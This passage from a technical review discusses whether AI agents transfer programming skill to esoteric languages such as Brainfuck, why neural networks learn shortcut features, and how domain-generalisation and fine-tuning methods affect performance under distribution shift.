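One reading of these results is that the agents applied what they knew to a new language by writing Python programs that generated the code. Human programmers similarly use a compiler instead of writing long machine code by hand. To write a correct generator, an agent has to know exactly what each of Brainfuck's eight commands does and how to build copying, comparison and branching from them. It must also adapt its methods to the language. For a problem about rotated strings, Opus 4.6 rejected the usual solution because searching for text is awkward in Brainfuck, and chose to compare every possible rotation instead.

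The other reading is that the agents avoided the unfamiliar language. Once a few helper functions worked, they could do most of their reasoning in Python, a language they had been trained on extensively. Two agents that solved most of the problems with generators solved only about a third when generators were banned, which fits this reading. An agent that needs a generator would also struggle if it could not run code or had to maintain Brainfuck that someone else had written.

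But the ban made the task harder in a way that has little to do with familiarity. A model could understand every command and still misplace an arrow while writing thousands of symbols. Shakespeare is a better test of the avoidance reading because its programs are closer to English and easier to write directly. In an online summary of the June study, Sharma and colleagues report that the ban barely affected results in Shakespeare or Whitespace. GPT-5.4 had solved at most two of the 80 Shakespeare problems in EsoLang-Bench, but it solved all of them with the agent's tools. It therefore did more than translate everything through Python.

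The Whitespace results are harder to interpret. According to the online summary, the agents solve Whitespace problems without a generator, but in the paper's appendix, Opus 4.6 builds a Whitespace generator before the first problem and uses it from then on.

The evidence suggests that the strongest agents can transfer their programming skills to a language they have hardly seen, though there is a limit to how much code they can reliably write directly in it. In the Parallel-SFT experiment, which tested transfer between common languages, further training made a model's internal representations of equivalent programs more similar. In the Brainfuck task, by contrast, the model's weights did not change, and much of the link between Python and Brainfuck was in files that the agent wrote.

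### Are these languages simply hard?

People find these languages hard too, so the models' low scores might reflect the languages' awkward design more than their absence from the training data. Sharma and Chopra did not measure how well people do, but one of them wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only an interpreter and the documentation given to the models. A person can therefore do the task with enough time and the ability to run code, though not necessarily in one attempt, as the simplest prompting method required.

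Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone cannot explain the scores, because AI systems have solved mathematical olympiad problems and found new results in mathematics. But someone who can prove a difficult theorem may still make mistakes when writing 24,500 characters of Brainfuck. They also point out that models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. But Rust is far more convenient to write than Brainfuck. They acknowledge that establishing the cause would take a controlled experiment, for example with an artificial language whose complexity stays fixed while its share of the training data varies.

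The June study provides better evidence. The four languages used in both studies were equally rare in GPT-5.4 xhigh's training data each time, yet its success rate on them rose from 5% to almost 100%. Scarce training data therefore did not prevent it from solving the problems. Scarcity may still explain why the model needed to test and revise so much, since it could solve all 80 problems in Python without doing so.

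### Private and invented languages

None of the languages in the two studies is completely new to the models. Brainfuck dates from 1993, and explanations and sample programs are easy to find online. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were absent from training, and they suggest building a new one to rule out earlier exposure.

CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses a language that its creator invented and keeps private. The model receives no documentation, only a list of valid symbols, one sample program with its output, and a problem. In one case, the sample program prints powers of two and the model has to print the Fibonacci sequence. The model can run up to 50 programs to work out the rules. A correct program on attempt n earns

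100 − 2(n − 1)

points, and the final score is the average over 30 problems, five for each of six levels of difficulty.

Nine of the first 16 models tested on EsoBench solved exactly one sixth of the problems. That is the share of problems at the lowest level, which requires no knowledge of the language, so these models may have learned almost nothing about it. Their scores are a poor guide to what the agents of 2026 can do. EsoBench also tests whether a model can discover rules by experiment, which is harder than following documented rules.

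Models can do better when a new language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) reports that models given documentation and a few examples could write some correct programs in four esoteric languages, though far fewer than in common ones. One of the four was Pyth, a very compact language based on Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than they found in the five languages they tested.

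*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests newer models on FORM, a rare but practical language for manipulating long mathematical expressions. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any task in one set of 100, but GLM-5.3 solved 46.9% of another set of 32 tasks that depend less on FORM's peculiar idioms. GLM-5.3 must have already learned some FORM to do this, although the study describes FORM as a language the models have to use without prior training. The failures on the first set show gaps in what the models remembered, but not whether they could learn the language from a manual.

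A stronger test would give the best current agents a manual and an interpreter for an unpublished language. Sharma and Chopra planned private tests that could include newly created languages, with the first update to their benchmark due on 1 November 2026.

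## Why does training favour features that do not transfer?

Training lowers a network's average loss on its training data, and the feature that lowers it most may fail on other data. Networks also tend to rely on features that are easy to extract, even when features that are harder to extract predict the label more reliably. According to one theory, networks can also learn features unrelated to the label because of the way their neurons learn.

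### Rules that pass the usual tests

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes the held-out test but fails when the distribution shifts. The intended rule works in both cases. People have to judge which rule is intended, because nothing in the training data identifies it.

Shortcut learning requires training data in which an unintended feature predicts the label, and a learner that uses that feature. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others, so recognising the hospital let the network predict pneumonia reasonably well. Larger datasets do not remove such correlations, because many of them reflect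 real regularities, such as cows usually standing on grass.

### When the shortcut is the best rule

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, which are equally common, and can use two cues, texture and shape. In the training photographs, texture indicates the right animal 95% of the time and shape 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). The cues are independent given the label, so a misleading texture does not make a misleading shape any more likely.

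If a cue is right with probability p, the strength of its evidence is its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). This is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for texture and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for shape. The optimal rule adds the log-odds of the cues that point to "cat", subtracts those of the cues that point to "dog", and answers "cat" if the result is positive. When the two cues disagree, the rule always follows texture, which is right in about 68% of those cases. It therefore gives the same answers as texture alone and is right 95% of the time, and shape affects only how confident the rule is.

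On drawings where texture is uninformative and shape is as reliable as before, the classifier's rule still follows texture, so its accuracy falls to 50%, while shape alone would give 90%. Training worked as intended, so more photographs from the same source or a better training algorithm would only bring the network closer to the same rule.

Another reliable cue would help. If posture also identifies the animal correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other cues, then shape and posture have combined log-odds of 4.39 and together outweigh texture. The optimal rule then scores 98.1% on photographs and 90% on drawings.

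Something similar happens in code. In Kusama and colleagues' data, a model that marked every log statement in an error-handling block as an error would usually be right in JavaScript but wrong more than half the time in Python.

### Easier features can beat better ones

Networks can also rely on the less predictive of two features. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separating a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated artificial data to vary the two independently.

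Each example has a label, −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, s for a potential shortcut and c for the core feature. The sign of each number matches the label with a set probability, which is the feature's predictivity. The network sees only a list of 100 numbers,

x = a·s·u + b·c·v,

where u and v are random directions of length one. The factors a and b control availability. Raising a makes the shortcut's trace in the input larger, but the shortcut is no more reliable than before.

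Both features carry information, so even an optimal classifier relies on the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias, the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. To estimate reliance, they fed in 900 combinations of s and c and checked how closely the answers followed the sign of each.

When the core feature and the amplified shortcut were each right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the shortcut. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. One such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

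When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. The bias also depended on the activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The common ReLU function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks with ReLU or tanh, which are both nonlinear, had a larger bias than linear networks, which pass the sum on unchanged. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce the bias.

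Training may favour these features partly because the network learns them faster. If a feature s is amplified by a factor a and the network multiplies it by a weight w, it contributes w·a·s to the output. A step of gradient descent changes w in proportion to a·s, so it changes the contribution in proportion to a²s². An eightfold amplification therefore makes the feature's influence grow 64 times as fast at first. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, the loss is small, so training does little to make it learn other features. But speed cannot be the whole explanation, because amplified features have the same speed advantage in linear models, and the linear models in this study showed little bias.

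Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer mathematically. In their approximation, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, however available each is. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

a·μ > b·ν,

where μ and ν are the average values of s and c among examples labelled +1. For a shortcut that is right 85% of the time and a core feature that is right 90% of the time, these averages are 1.04 and 1.28. The shortcut then needs only about 24% more amplification to come out ahead. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so it may be tiny near the threshold. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that shortcut features can dominate linear networks as well, so the absence of bias in linear models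 may depend on how Hermann and colleagues built their data.

They then tested whether availability matters in images. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time, so an optimal classifier would follow the bird whenever a less reliable background disagreed with it. But as the background became more predictive in training, the networks made many more mistakes on images where bird and background disagreed. The networks made fewer of these mistakes when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour.

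This is stronger evidence for availability than the texture tests. Nobody knows exactly how predictive texture and shape are in ImageNet photographs, so a network that follows texture might be using the more predictive cue.

### Simplicity bias

Many researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Networks fit their training data with simple functions even when more complex ones would fit equally well. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph in each training image. One class always showed a 0 and a car, the other a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that every network Shah's team trained relied entirely on the digit, and that replacing the photograph did not change its answers. Larger networks, regularisation and combinations of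 several networks did not help.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared more cues, each equally predictive of the class. In one experiment, they trained networks on simple shapes whose colour, outline, size and orientation all indicated the same one of three classes. They then tested the networks on shapes whose cues indicated different classes. If red, circular and large all meant class 1 in training, and blue, triangular and small all meant class 3, then the class a network assigns to a large blue triangle shows whether it is using size.

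Three networks with quite different designs, including a ResNet and a transformer, classified shapes almost entirely by colour. When colour was uninformative in every training image, they used size. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though none of these fully explained their answers. This order hardly changed across designs or random starting weights.

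To explain this, Scimeca and colleagues considered all the settings of a network's weights that fit the training data. Some classify by colour and others by outline, and the two rules give different answers on images whose colour and outline indicate different classes. They found that the colour settings take up far more of the space of possible weights. The loss also changes more gradually around them, so small changes to the weights do less harm. Training from random weights is therefore more likely to produce a colour rule.

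They link this abundance to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes a function. Earlier theoretical work had found that far more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones. The cues that networks favoured tended to have lower estimated complexity, though this is a correlation across a few cues. Lack of ability does not explain why the networks ignored outline, because the same networks learned to classify by outline when the labels required it.

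### Changing the preference

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found that changing a network's design can make a large difference to its simplicity bias, which suggests that the bias is not an unavoidable effect of gradient descent. In a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph test, a ReLU network relied on the digits. When only the photographs were informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

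The researchers then searched for better activation functions. A program trained a network with a candidate function, measured its loss on a validation set, adjusted the function to reduce that loss and repeated the process with new random weights. In one search, only the photographs in the validation set predicted the label, and in another, only the digits did. Each search produced a function that made the network rely more on the half that predicted the label in validation, even though both halves still predicted it in the training images.

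Even after the shift towards photographs, the network remained less accurate on them than one trained on photographs alone, and with long enough training it went back to relying mainly on digits. The method also needed a validation set that already indicated which half to use, and someone who does not know how the new domain will differ has no such set.

Simplicity bias is also often useful, so reducing it everywhere would be a mistake. On ordinary image classification, Teney and colleagues found activation functions that were barely better than ReLU, and some closely resembled GELU, a widely used smooth variant. Designs that favour more complex functions did help on other problems, such as tables of mixed data.

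### What counts as simple?

The explanation becomes circular if "simple" just means "whatever networks learn first". *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several competing definitions of simplicity: few straight segments in the boundary between classes, slow variation across the input, few parameters, a short description, or being easy to read out of an untrained network. These measures probably agree in most cases, but researchers have not settled on one.

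The easiest features to learn are not always fine details such as texture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that when texture defines the classes, networks learn a few coarse patterns instead of many fine ones, even though the fine ones predict the label better.

Paren avoids the problem by using a task of known difficulty. The input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. Looking at only some of those positions reveals nothing about the label, so longer strings are harder to learn. Flipping some labels at random makes the feature less predictive without changing its length.

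In one experiment, Paren trained transformers and plain fully connected networks on 8,000 examples. Each input contained five short features that were each right 60% of the time and one feature that was always right. Both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the perfect feature once it was 10 bits long, or 14 bits when the weak features had only two bits each. With fresh examples at every step, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse. Across the experiments, transformers handled unreliable labels better but had more trouble with long features. The transformers were about 35 times as large and used different training settings, so their design may not be the only reason for these differences.

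More data can make a complex feature worth learning, as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue. They treat learning as an attempt to send the training labels in as few bits as possible. The message has to describe the rule and then correct its mistakes, so its total length for n examples is

L(rule) + n · (bits per label needed to correct the rule).

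Encoding labels takes about 0.47 bits per label with a rule that is right 90% of the time, and about 0.29 with one that is right 95% of the time. If the more accurate rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it reduces the total description length only after about 5,500 examples. With fewer examples, a compressor should use the simpler rule. Marty and colleagues found that as the amount of data grew, networks moved between features in the same order as ideal compressors.

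This account also implies that more data helps when the core feature is more predictive but harder to learn, but not when the shortcut is the best predictor. In the cat-and-dog example, texture predicts the label better than shape does, so extra photographs would never lead the network to switch to shape.

### Features that do not predict the label

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, propose a mechanism that does not require any spurious correlation. They consider data with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, in which every input is a sum of features,

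x = y · Σ zⱼmⱼ (over core features) + Σ zⱼmⱼ (over background features).

Each mⱼ is a direction in the input, at right angles to the others, and zⱼ is the strength of that feature in the example. In training, all strengths lie between 0 and 1. The core features change sign with the label, so they identify it perfectly. The background features have the same distribution for both labels, so they don't help predict the label. Under shift, the strengths of the background features lie between −1 and 0, and the core features don't change. A rule based only on the core features would work equally well on both domains.

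A ReLU neuron outputs its pre-activation, w·x, when this is positive, and zero otherwise. If the neuron's output counts in favour of the label +1, each example that activates it, and that the network does not yet classify confidently, adds a small multiple of y·x to w. An example labelled +1 therefore adds both its core features and its background features to w. In an example labelled −1, the core features also have a minus sign, which cancels the label's, so the step again adds the core features but subtracts the background ones.

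At first, the neuron responds to some examples of both labels. Each step increases the core part of w, while the background part goes up and down with little net change. As the core part grows, w·x rises for examples labelled +1 and falls for those labelled −1, until the neuron hardly responds to the −1 examples. Examples that don't activate the neuron don't change its weights, so the steps that subtracted the background stop, and each remaining step adds a little more of it.

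If a background feature has an average strength of 0.5 and examples with both labels activate a neuron, the two labels contribute +0.5 and −0.5 to its weights, which cancel. Once only examples labelled +1 activate the neuron, the contributions are +0.5 and 0, which no longer cancel. In a linear network, every example continues to affect every neuron, so the contributions keep cancelling. Zhang and colleagues prove that background features then have almost no effect on the weights.

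Suppose that, after training, the core features contribute 1 to the pre-activation for an example labelled +1 and the background features contribute 0.8. The neuron outputs 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the background contribution changes sign, the output falls by almost nine tenths, to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, although the core features have not changed. If the background contribution fell to −1 or below, the neuron would output 0.

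Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss of such a network becomes small on the training distribution but stays large under the shift. They use the hinge loss, which also penalises correct answers given with low confidence. With an output of 0.2, the network in the example would still choose the right label if the neurons for the other label stayed inactive. The theorem shows that contamination weakens the evidence for the right answer, but this doesn't always produce a wrong one. With hundreds of classes, though, another class could easily score higher than the weakened correct one.

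In simulations, the effect also occurred with other activation functions, such as GELU and tanh, and with a different training algorithm. There is some evidence for it in larger networks. Zhang and colleagues added a brick-red border, unrelated to the label, to the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Pictures of what the network's filters responded to then showed clear differences in colour. They also found that neurons in trained networks responded strongly to only a few classes, as the theory requires. However, many layers already showed this pattern before training, which weakens this evidence.

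### Copying a robust network

Their main experiment tests whether a network generalises if it learns good representations directly. For each of several CLIP models, which served as teachers, they created a student with the same design but random starting weights and trained it on ImageNet photographs to produce the same representations. They then fitted a linear classifier to the representations of each teacher and student, again using only ImageNet.

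The table gives accuracy in per cent for a CLIP ResNet-50, a much larger CLIP ResNet and their students.

| Test set | CLIP ResNet-50 | Its student | Larger CLIP ResNet | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 69.9 | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 68.5 |
| ObjectNet | 37.7 | 32.7 | 56.9 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 17.3 | 8.3 | 53.8 | 36.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.2 | 38.2 | 73.7 | 55.0 |
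| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.9 | 21.0 | 48.5 | 32.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 39.4 | 31.6 | 60.6 | 48.3 |

Both students came within a point of their teachers on ImageNet but trailed them by 8 and 12 points on average under shift. Across the models, imitation closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary ImageNet networks and CLIP. In some other comparisons, the students also trailed their teachers without a shift, so their failures under shift could partly reflect poor imitation. A student transformer was almost six points less accurate than its teacher on ImageNet, and the students also lagged on in-distribution data from wildlife cameras and DomainNet.

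Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, because any such correlations in the teacher's representations should affect the student just as much. But the student was trained to match its teacher only on photographs, and many functions that agree on photographs disagree on drawings. Contamination and a preference for simpler functions are two possible reasons why the student and teacher disagree on drawings.

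The teachers may also have done better because they had trained on drawings. Zhang and colleagues dismissed this kind of data leakage by citing the 2023 pruning study. That argument no longer holds for renditions such as drawings, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that the pruned data still contained millions of them and that CLIP's accuracy on renditions depends heavily on training on such images.

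The pattern in the table fits this explanation fairly well. The ResNet-50 student lost 13 points on ImageNet-R and 11 on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with one point on the new photographs of ImageNetV2. Renditions cannot directly explain the losses on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, but the teachers may also have trained on more unusual photographs. Researchers could separate the explanations by repeating the experiment with a teacher that had never trained on renditions. If its student still fell far behind on drawings, leakage could not be the cause.

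Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on diverse data keeps background features separate from core features rather than removing them, so that a linear classifier can ignore the background features. In a small test, they trained classifiers on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on sketches. A classifier built on CLIP ResNet-50 scored 85.7%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.5%. A linear classifier also identified a picture's style more accurately from CLIP's representations (0.19% error) than from the ordinary network's (1.02%), so the network that transferred better had kept its style information in an easily readable form. However, CLIP had probably trained on many sketches, so this test has the same leakage problem.

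### Learning a shortcut without failing

A network that has learned a shortcut does not always fail on a new domain. Li (2026) shows why in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, using a classifier that sees only two cues, each pointing to one of two labels. The core cue is right with probability (1 + γ)/2 in every domain. The shortcut is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ can change between domains. If γ or ρ is 1, the corresponding cue is always right. If it is 0, the cue is no better than guessing, and if it is negative, the cue is wrong more often than right.

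The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. Li trains it with logistic loss, a standard classification loss, plus a penalty on large weights. If the core cue is always right and the shortcut is right more often than not in training, the classifier gives some weight to the shortcut but more to the core cue. The core cue then determines every answer, so the classifier makes no mistakes in any domain, and the shortcut affects only its confidence.

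If the core cue is sometimes wrong, the classifier switches to following the shortcut when

ρ(train) > γ.

On a new domain, following the shortcut instead of the core cue changes the error rate by

(γ − ρ(test)) / 2.

In the cat-and-dog example, shape has γ = 0.80 and texture has ρ = 0.90 in training, so the classifier follows texture. On drawings with uninformative texture, ρ is 0 and, by the formula, following texture instead of shape raises the error rate by 40 points, from 10% to 50%. When the same classifier is used on a domain where texture is still right 92% of the time, ρ is 0.84, and following texture gives a slightly lower error rate than following shape.

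When the training data come from several domains, ρ(train) is the average over them, weighted by their share of the data. Adding drawings with uninformative texture to the photographs lowers this average, and the classifier switches to shape once drawings make up more than one ninth of the data. The exact threshold means little because the reliabilities in the example are invented, but it illustrates how a modest share of drawings can change which rule is best. Using image classifiers, Mayilvahanan and colleagues roughly estimated that renditions make up about 1% of ImageNet and 14% of the LAION data they studied.

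Li's thresholds apply to a linear classifier with two independent cues. Hermann and colleagues studied nonlinear networks and found that high availability could lead a network to follow a shortcut that was less reliable than the core feature even in training. The switch can therefore happen before ρ(train) reaches γ. Whether following the shortcut does harm still depends on how reliable the two cues are in the new domain.

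## Can training methods make models transfer better?

Methods designed to find rules shared by several training domains have rarely done much better than ordinary training when researchers tuned both with equal care. Methods that preserve what a network learned in pretraining have produced larger gains, though some of those gains may depend on pretraining data that already included the test domain.

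### Rules that hold in every training domain

Ordinary training pools examples from all the training domains, which hides how correlations differ between them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) keeps the domains separate. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies, so it may not hold elsewhere, while the link between a cow's shape and its label should be the same in both countries.

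Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), treats a network as an encoder Φ, which turns an input into a representation, followed by an output layer w. The objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every training domain e, with Φ held fixed.

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in domain e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The first line alone is ordinary training. The second line requires the same output layer to be optimal in every training domain. A representation of the background alone fails this condition, because grass is stronger evidence for a cow in one country than in the other.

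Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three numbers. The input X₁ influences the outcome Y, which in turn influences the input X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The best prediction from both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). This is 0.91 in a domain where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20, so a model trained on the pooled domains relies mostly on X₂. The rule "predict X₁" is less accurate in both domains, but it still works in a new domain where X₂ arises differently. Minimising the error in the worst training domain also favours X₂, because Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the domains' errors.

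The condition in the second line is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain. The practical version replaces it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

Φ is now the whole network, and w is a single number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output slightly up or down would lower the loss in some domain, the slope of that domain's loss with respect to w is not zero, so the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

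In Colored MNIST, a standard test for such methods, a network must tell low handwritten digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit also has a colour, which matches the label in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. Colour is right 85% of the time across the training domains, so it predicts the training labels better than shape does. If a network could use only one cue, a rough calculation suggests that λ would need to be about 20 before the practical objective favoured shape.

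Even with a well-chosen λ, IRM may not learn the right rule. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM failed on variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour was the stable cue. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) says that IRM often misses the invariant rule even in linear problems. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) points out that researchers have only some of the possible domains and a limited number of examples from each. With two domains, a spurious correlation can look stable by chance.

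### A fair comparison with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared fourteen algorithms, including IRM and ordinary training, on seven image datasets. Their software, DomainBed, trains on all but one domain and tests on the one left out, for each domain in turn. They tried 20 randomly chosen settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models. No other algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

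The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of some of the nine algorithms in the 2020 preprint. The columns differ in the data used to choose each algorithm's settings.

| Algorithm | Held-out images from the training domains | Each training domain left out in turn | Labelled images from the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
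| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors. DANN trains the encoder so that a second network cannot predict which domain an image came from. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains.

IRM slightly outperforms ordinary training only in the last column, where settings are chosen using test-domain labels, which nobody has for a truly new domain. That lead comes from Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind on average. When settings were chosen using held-out images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ordinary training 52.0%. Those images favour settings that make the network rely on colour, because colour is the better cue in the main training domains.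 IRM can therefore work on a problem designed for it, but ordinary validation does not find the settings it needs.

*OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift and finds that algorithms that do well on one have limitations on the other, so averaging results over datasets can hide differences between algorithms. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that many algorithms produced representations that were invariant across the training domains but not on unseen domains.

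DomainBed leaves open whether specialised objectives have an effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that many of the algorithms behave like ordinary training under some settings, for example when λ is close to zero, so a search over settings can hide a harmful objective. They also gave ordinary training a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, careful tuning and the kind of augmentation that had already helped on renditions, whereas earlier studies had often compared new algorithms with weaker versions. In the preprint, an ordinary network trained on photographs, cartoons and paintings recognised 79.1% of the sketches in PACS, a seven-class dataset.

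### When inputs that cause nothing are useful

The results may be disappointing because the rule common to all domains leaves out useful information. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute this to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. If a confounder changes between domains, the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome changes too.

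Take an invented case with three domains. In every domain, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But a hidden variable differs between the domains, so that average X is 0, 5 and 10 while average Y is 10, 5 and 0. If X varies little within each domain, a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, the opposite of the relation inside every domain. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Adding the domain's average X, written m, as a second input solves the problem, because

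Y = X − 2m + 10

fits all three domains. The average does not cause Y, but it carries information about the hidden variable. If the same pattern continues, the formula also works in a fourth domain.

Reddy and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation, where IRM and Group DRO behaved like ordinary training. Using summary statistics of X for each domain recovered the right direction, and adding an input related to the hidden variable improved predictions further. They cite a study of 16 real tabular datasets by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, in which models that used every available column did better on new domains than models restricted to likely causes. The 2026 conference version of *When Shift Happens* still concludes that invariant relationships alone are not enough.

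Their evidence from real data also comes from tables, not images or code, so confounding is only a possible explanation for the DomainBed results. A stand-in for a hidden variable is useful only if its link to that variable still holds after the shift. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals had such a stand-in, but it failed in hospitals it had not seen.

### Do larger shifts in training help?

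Another explanation is that ordinary training finds invariant rules by itself when the training domains differ enough. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) supports this explanation with theorems and experiments on artificial data.

One experiment on Colored MNIST changed the second training domain so that colour matched the label 50% of the time instead of 80%, and left the first at 90%. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

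| | First training domain | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, colour right 90% and 80% of the time | 83.6 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary training, colour right 90% and 50% of the time | 76.3 | 49.5 |
| IRM, colour right 90% and 80% of the time | 85.2 | 15.2 |
| IRM, colour right 90% and 50% of the time | 63.8 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 64.6 | 64.5 |

Making the training domains differ more raised accuracy on the unseen domain by 21 points, without any special objective. Training on grey images gave a score 15 points higher, so the network was still using colour.

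But the change also reduced colour's average reliability in training from 85% to 70%, below shape's 75%, and this alone would lead an ordinary classifier to prefer shape. An experiment could separate the size of the shift from the reliability of colour by comparing two domains where colour is right 85% of the time in each with two where it is right 100% and 70% of the time. The domains in the second pair differ much more from each other, but the pooled data are the same in both cases, so ordinary training should learn the same rule. IRM, which keeps the domains separate, could benefit from the difference.

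Zheng and Teng's regression experiment has the same problem. It resembles the example with X₁ and X₂, and Zheng and Teng increase the shift by adding domains in which X₂ is noisier. Ordinary training then relies less on X₂ because X₂ has become less informative. Their results support the narrower practical conclusion that training domains help when they break the spurious correlation. Adding drawings to a training set of photographs, for example, can break a spurious correlation with texture. The theorems also don't account for the number of examples per domain or the flexibility of the network, and they require more domains as the shift grows.

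Whether an invariant rule transfers better also depends on the size of the shift at test time. In a worked example from *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), the invariant rule has an excess error of 1/6 on the target for any shift t, while the rule that is best on the source has an excess error of t²/9. The source rule is better for a shift of 1 (0.11 against 0.17), but for a shift of 3 its excess error is six times that of the invariant rule. A few labelled target examples can be enough to choose between the rules, and fewer are needed when the shift is large.

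### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

A network pretrained on broad data may already encode both sketches and photographs usefully. Fine-tuning it on photographs can then make it worse at recognising sketches. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces part of this loss to the new output layer, which usually starts with random weights.

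The output layer starts out random, so its errors are large at first. Fine-tuning reduces them by changing the output layer and the pretrained features together. In the linear networks that Kumar and colleagues analyse, these updates change the features only in directions that occur in the training inputs. Features in other directions stay the same, while the output layer adapts to the changed ones.

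A network with two inputs shows the effect. Let the output be

v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained features and v is the output layer. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found the ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The output layer should then be v = 1, but it happens to start at 2. All training examples have x₂ = 0.

If we train only v, it falls to 1 and the network is correct on every input. If we train everything with very small steps, v falls to 1.82 and b₁ to 0.55. Their product is 1, so the network makes no errors on the training examples. But b₂ stays at 1, because no training example involved x₂. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network outputs 1.82 instead of 1.

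Training the output layer first avoids this. Once v is 1, the errors are zero, so further fine-tuning doesn't change the features. Real pretrained features are imperfect, so fine-tuning them still helps, but it starts from smaller errors.

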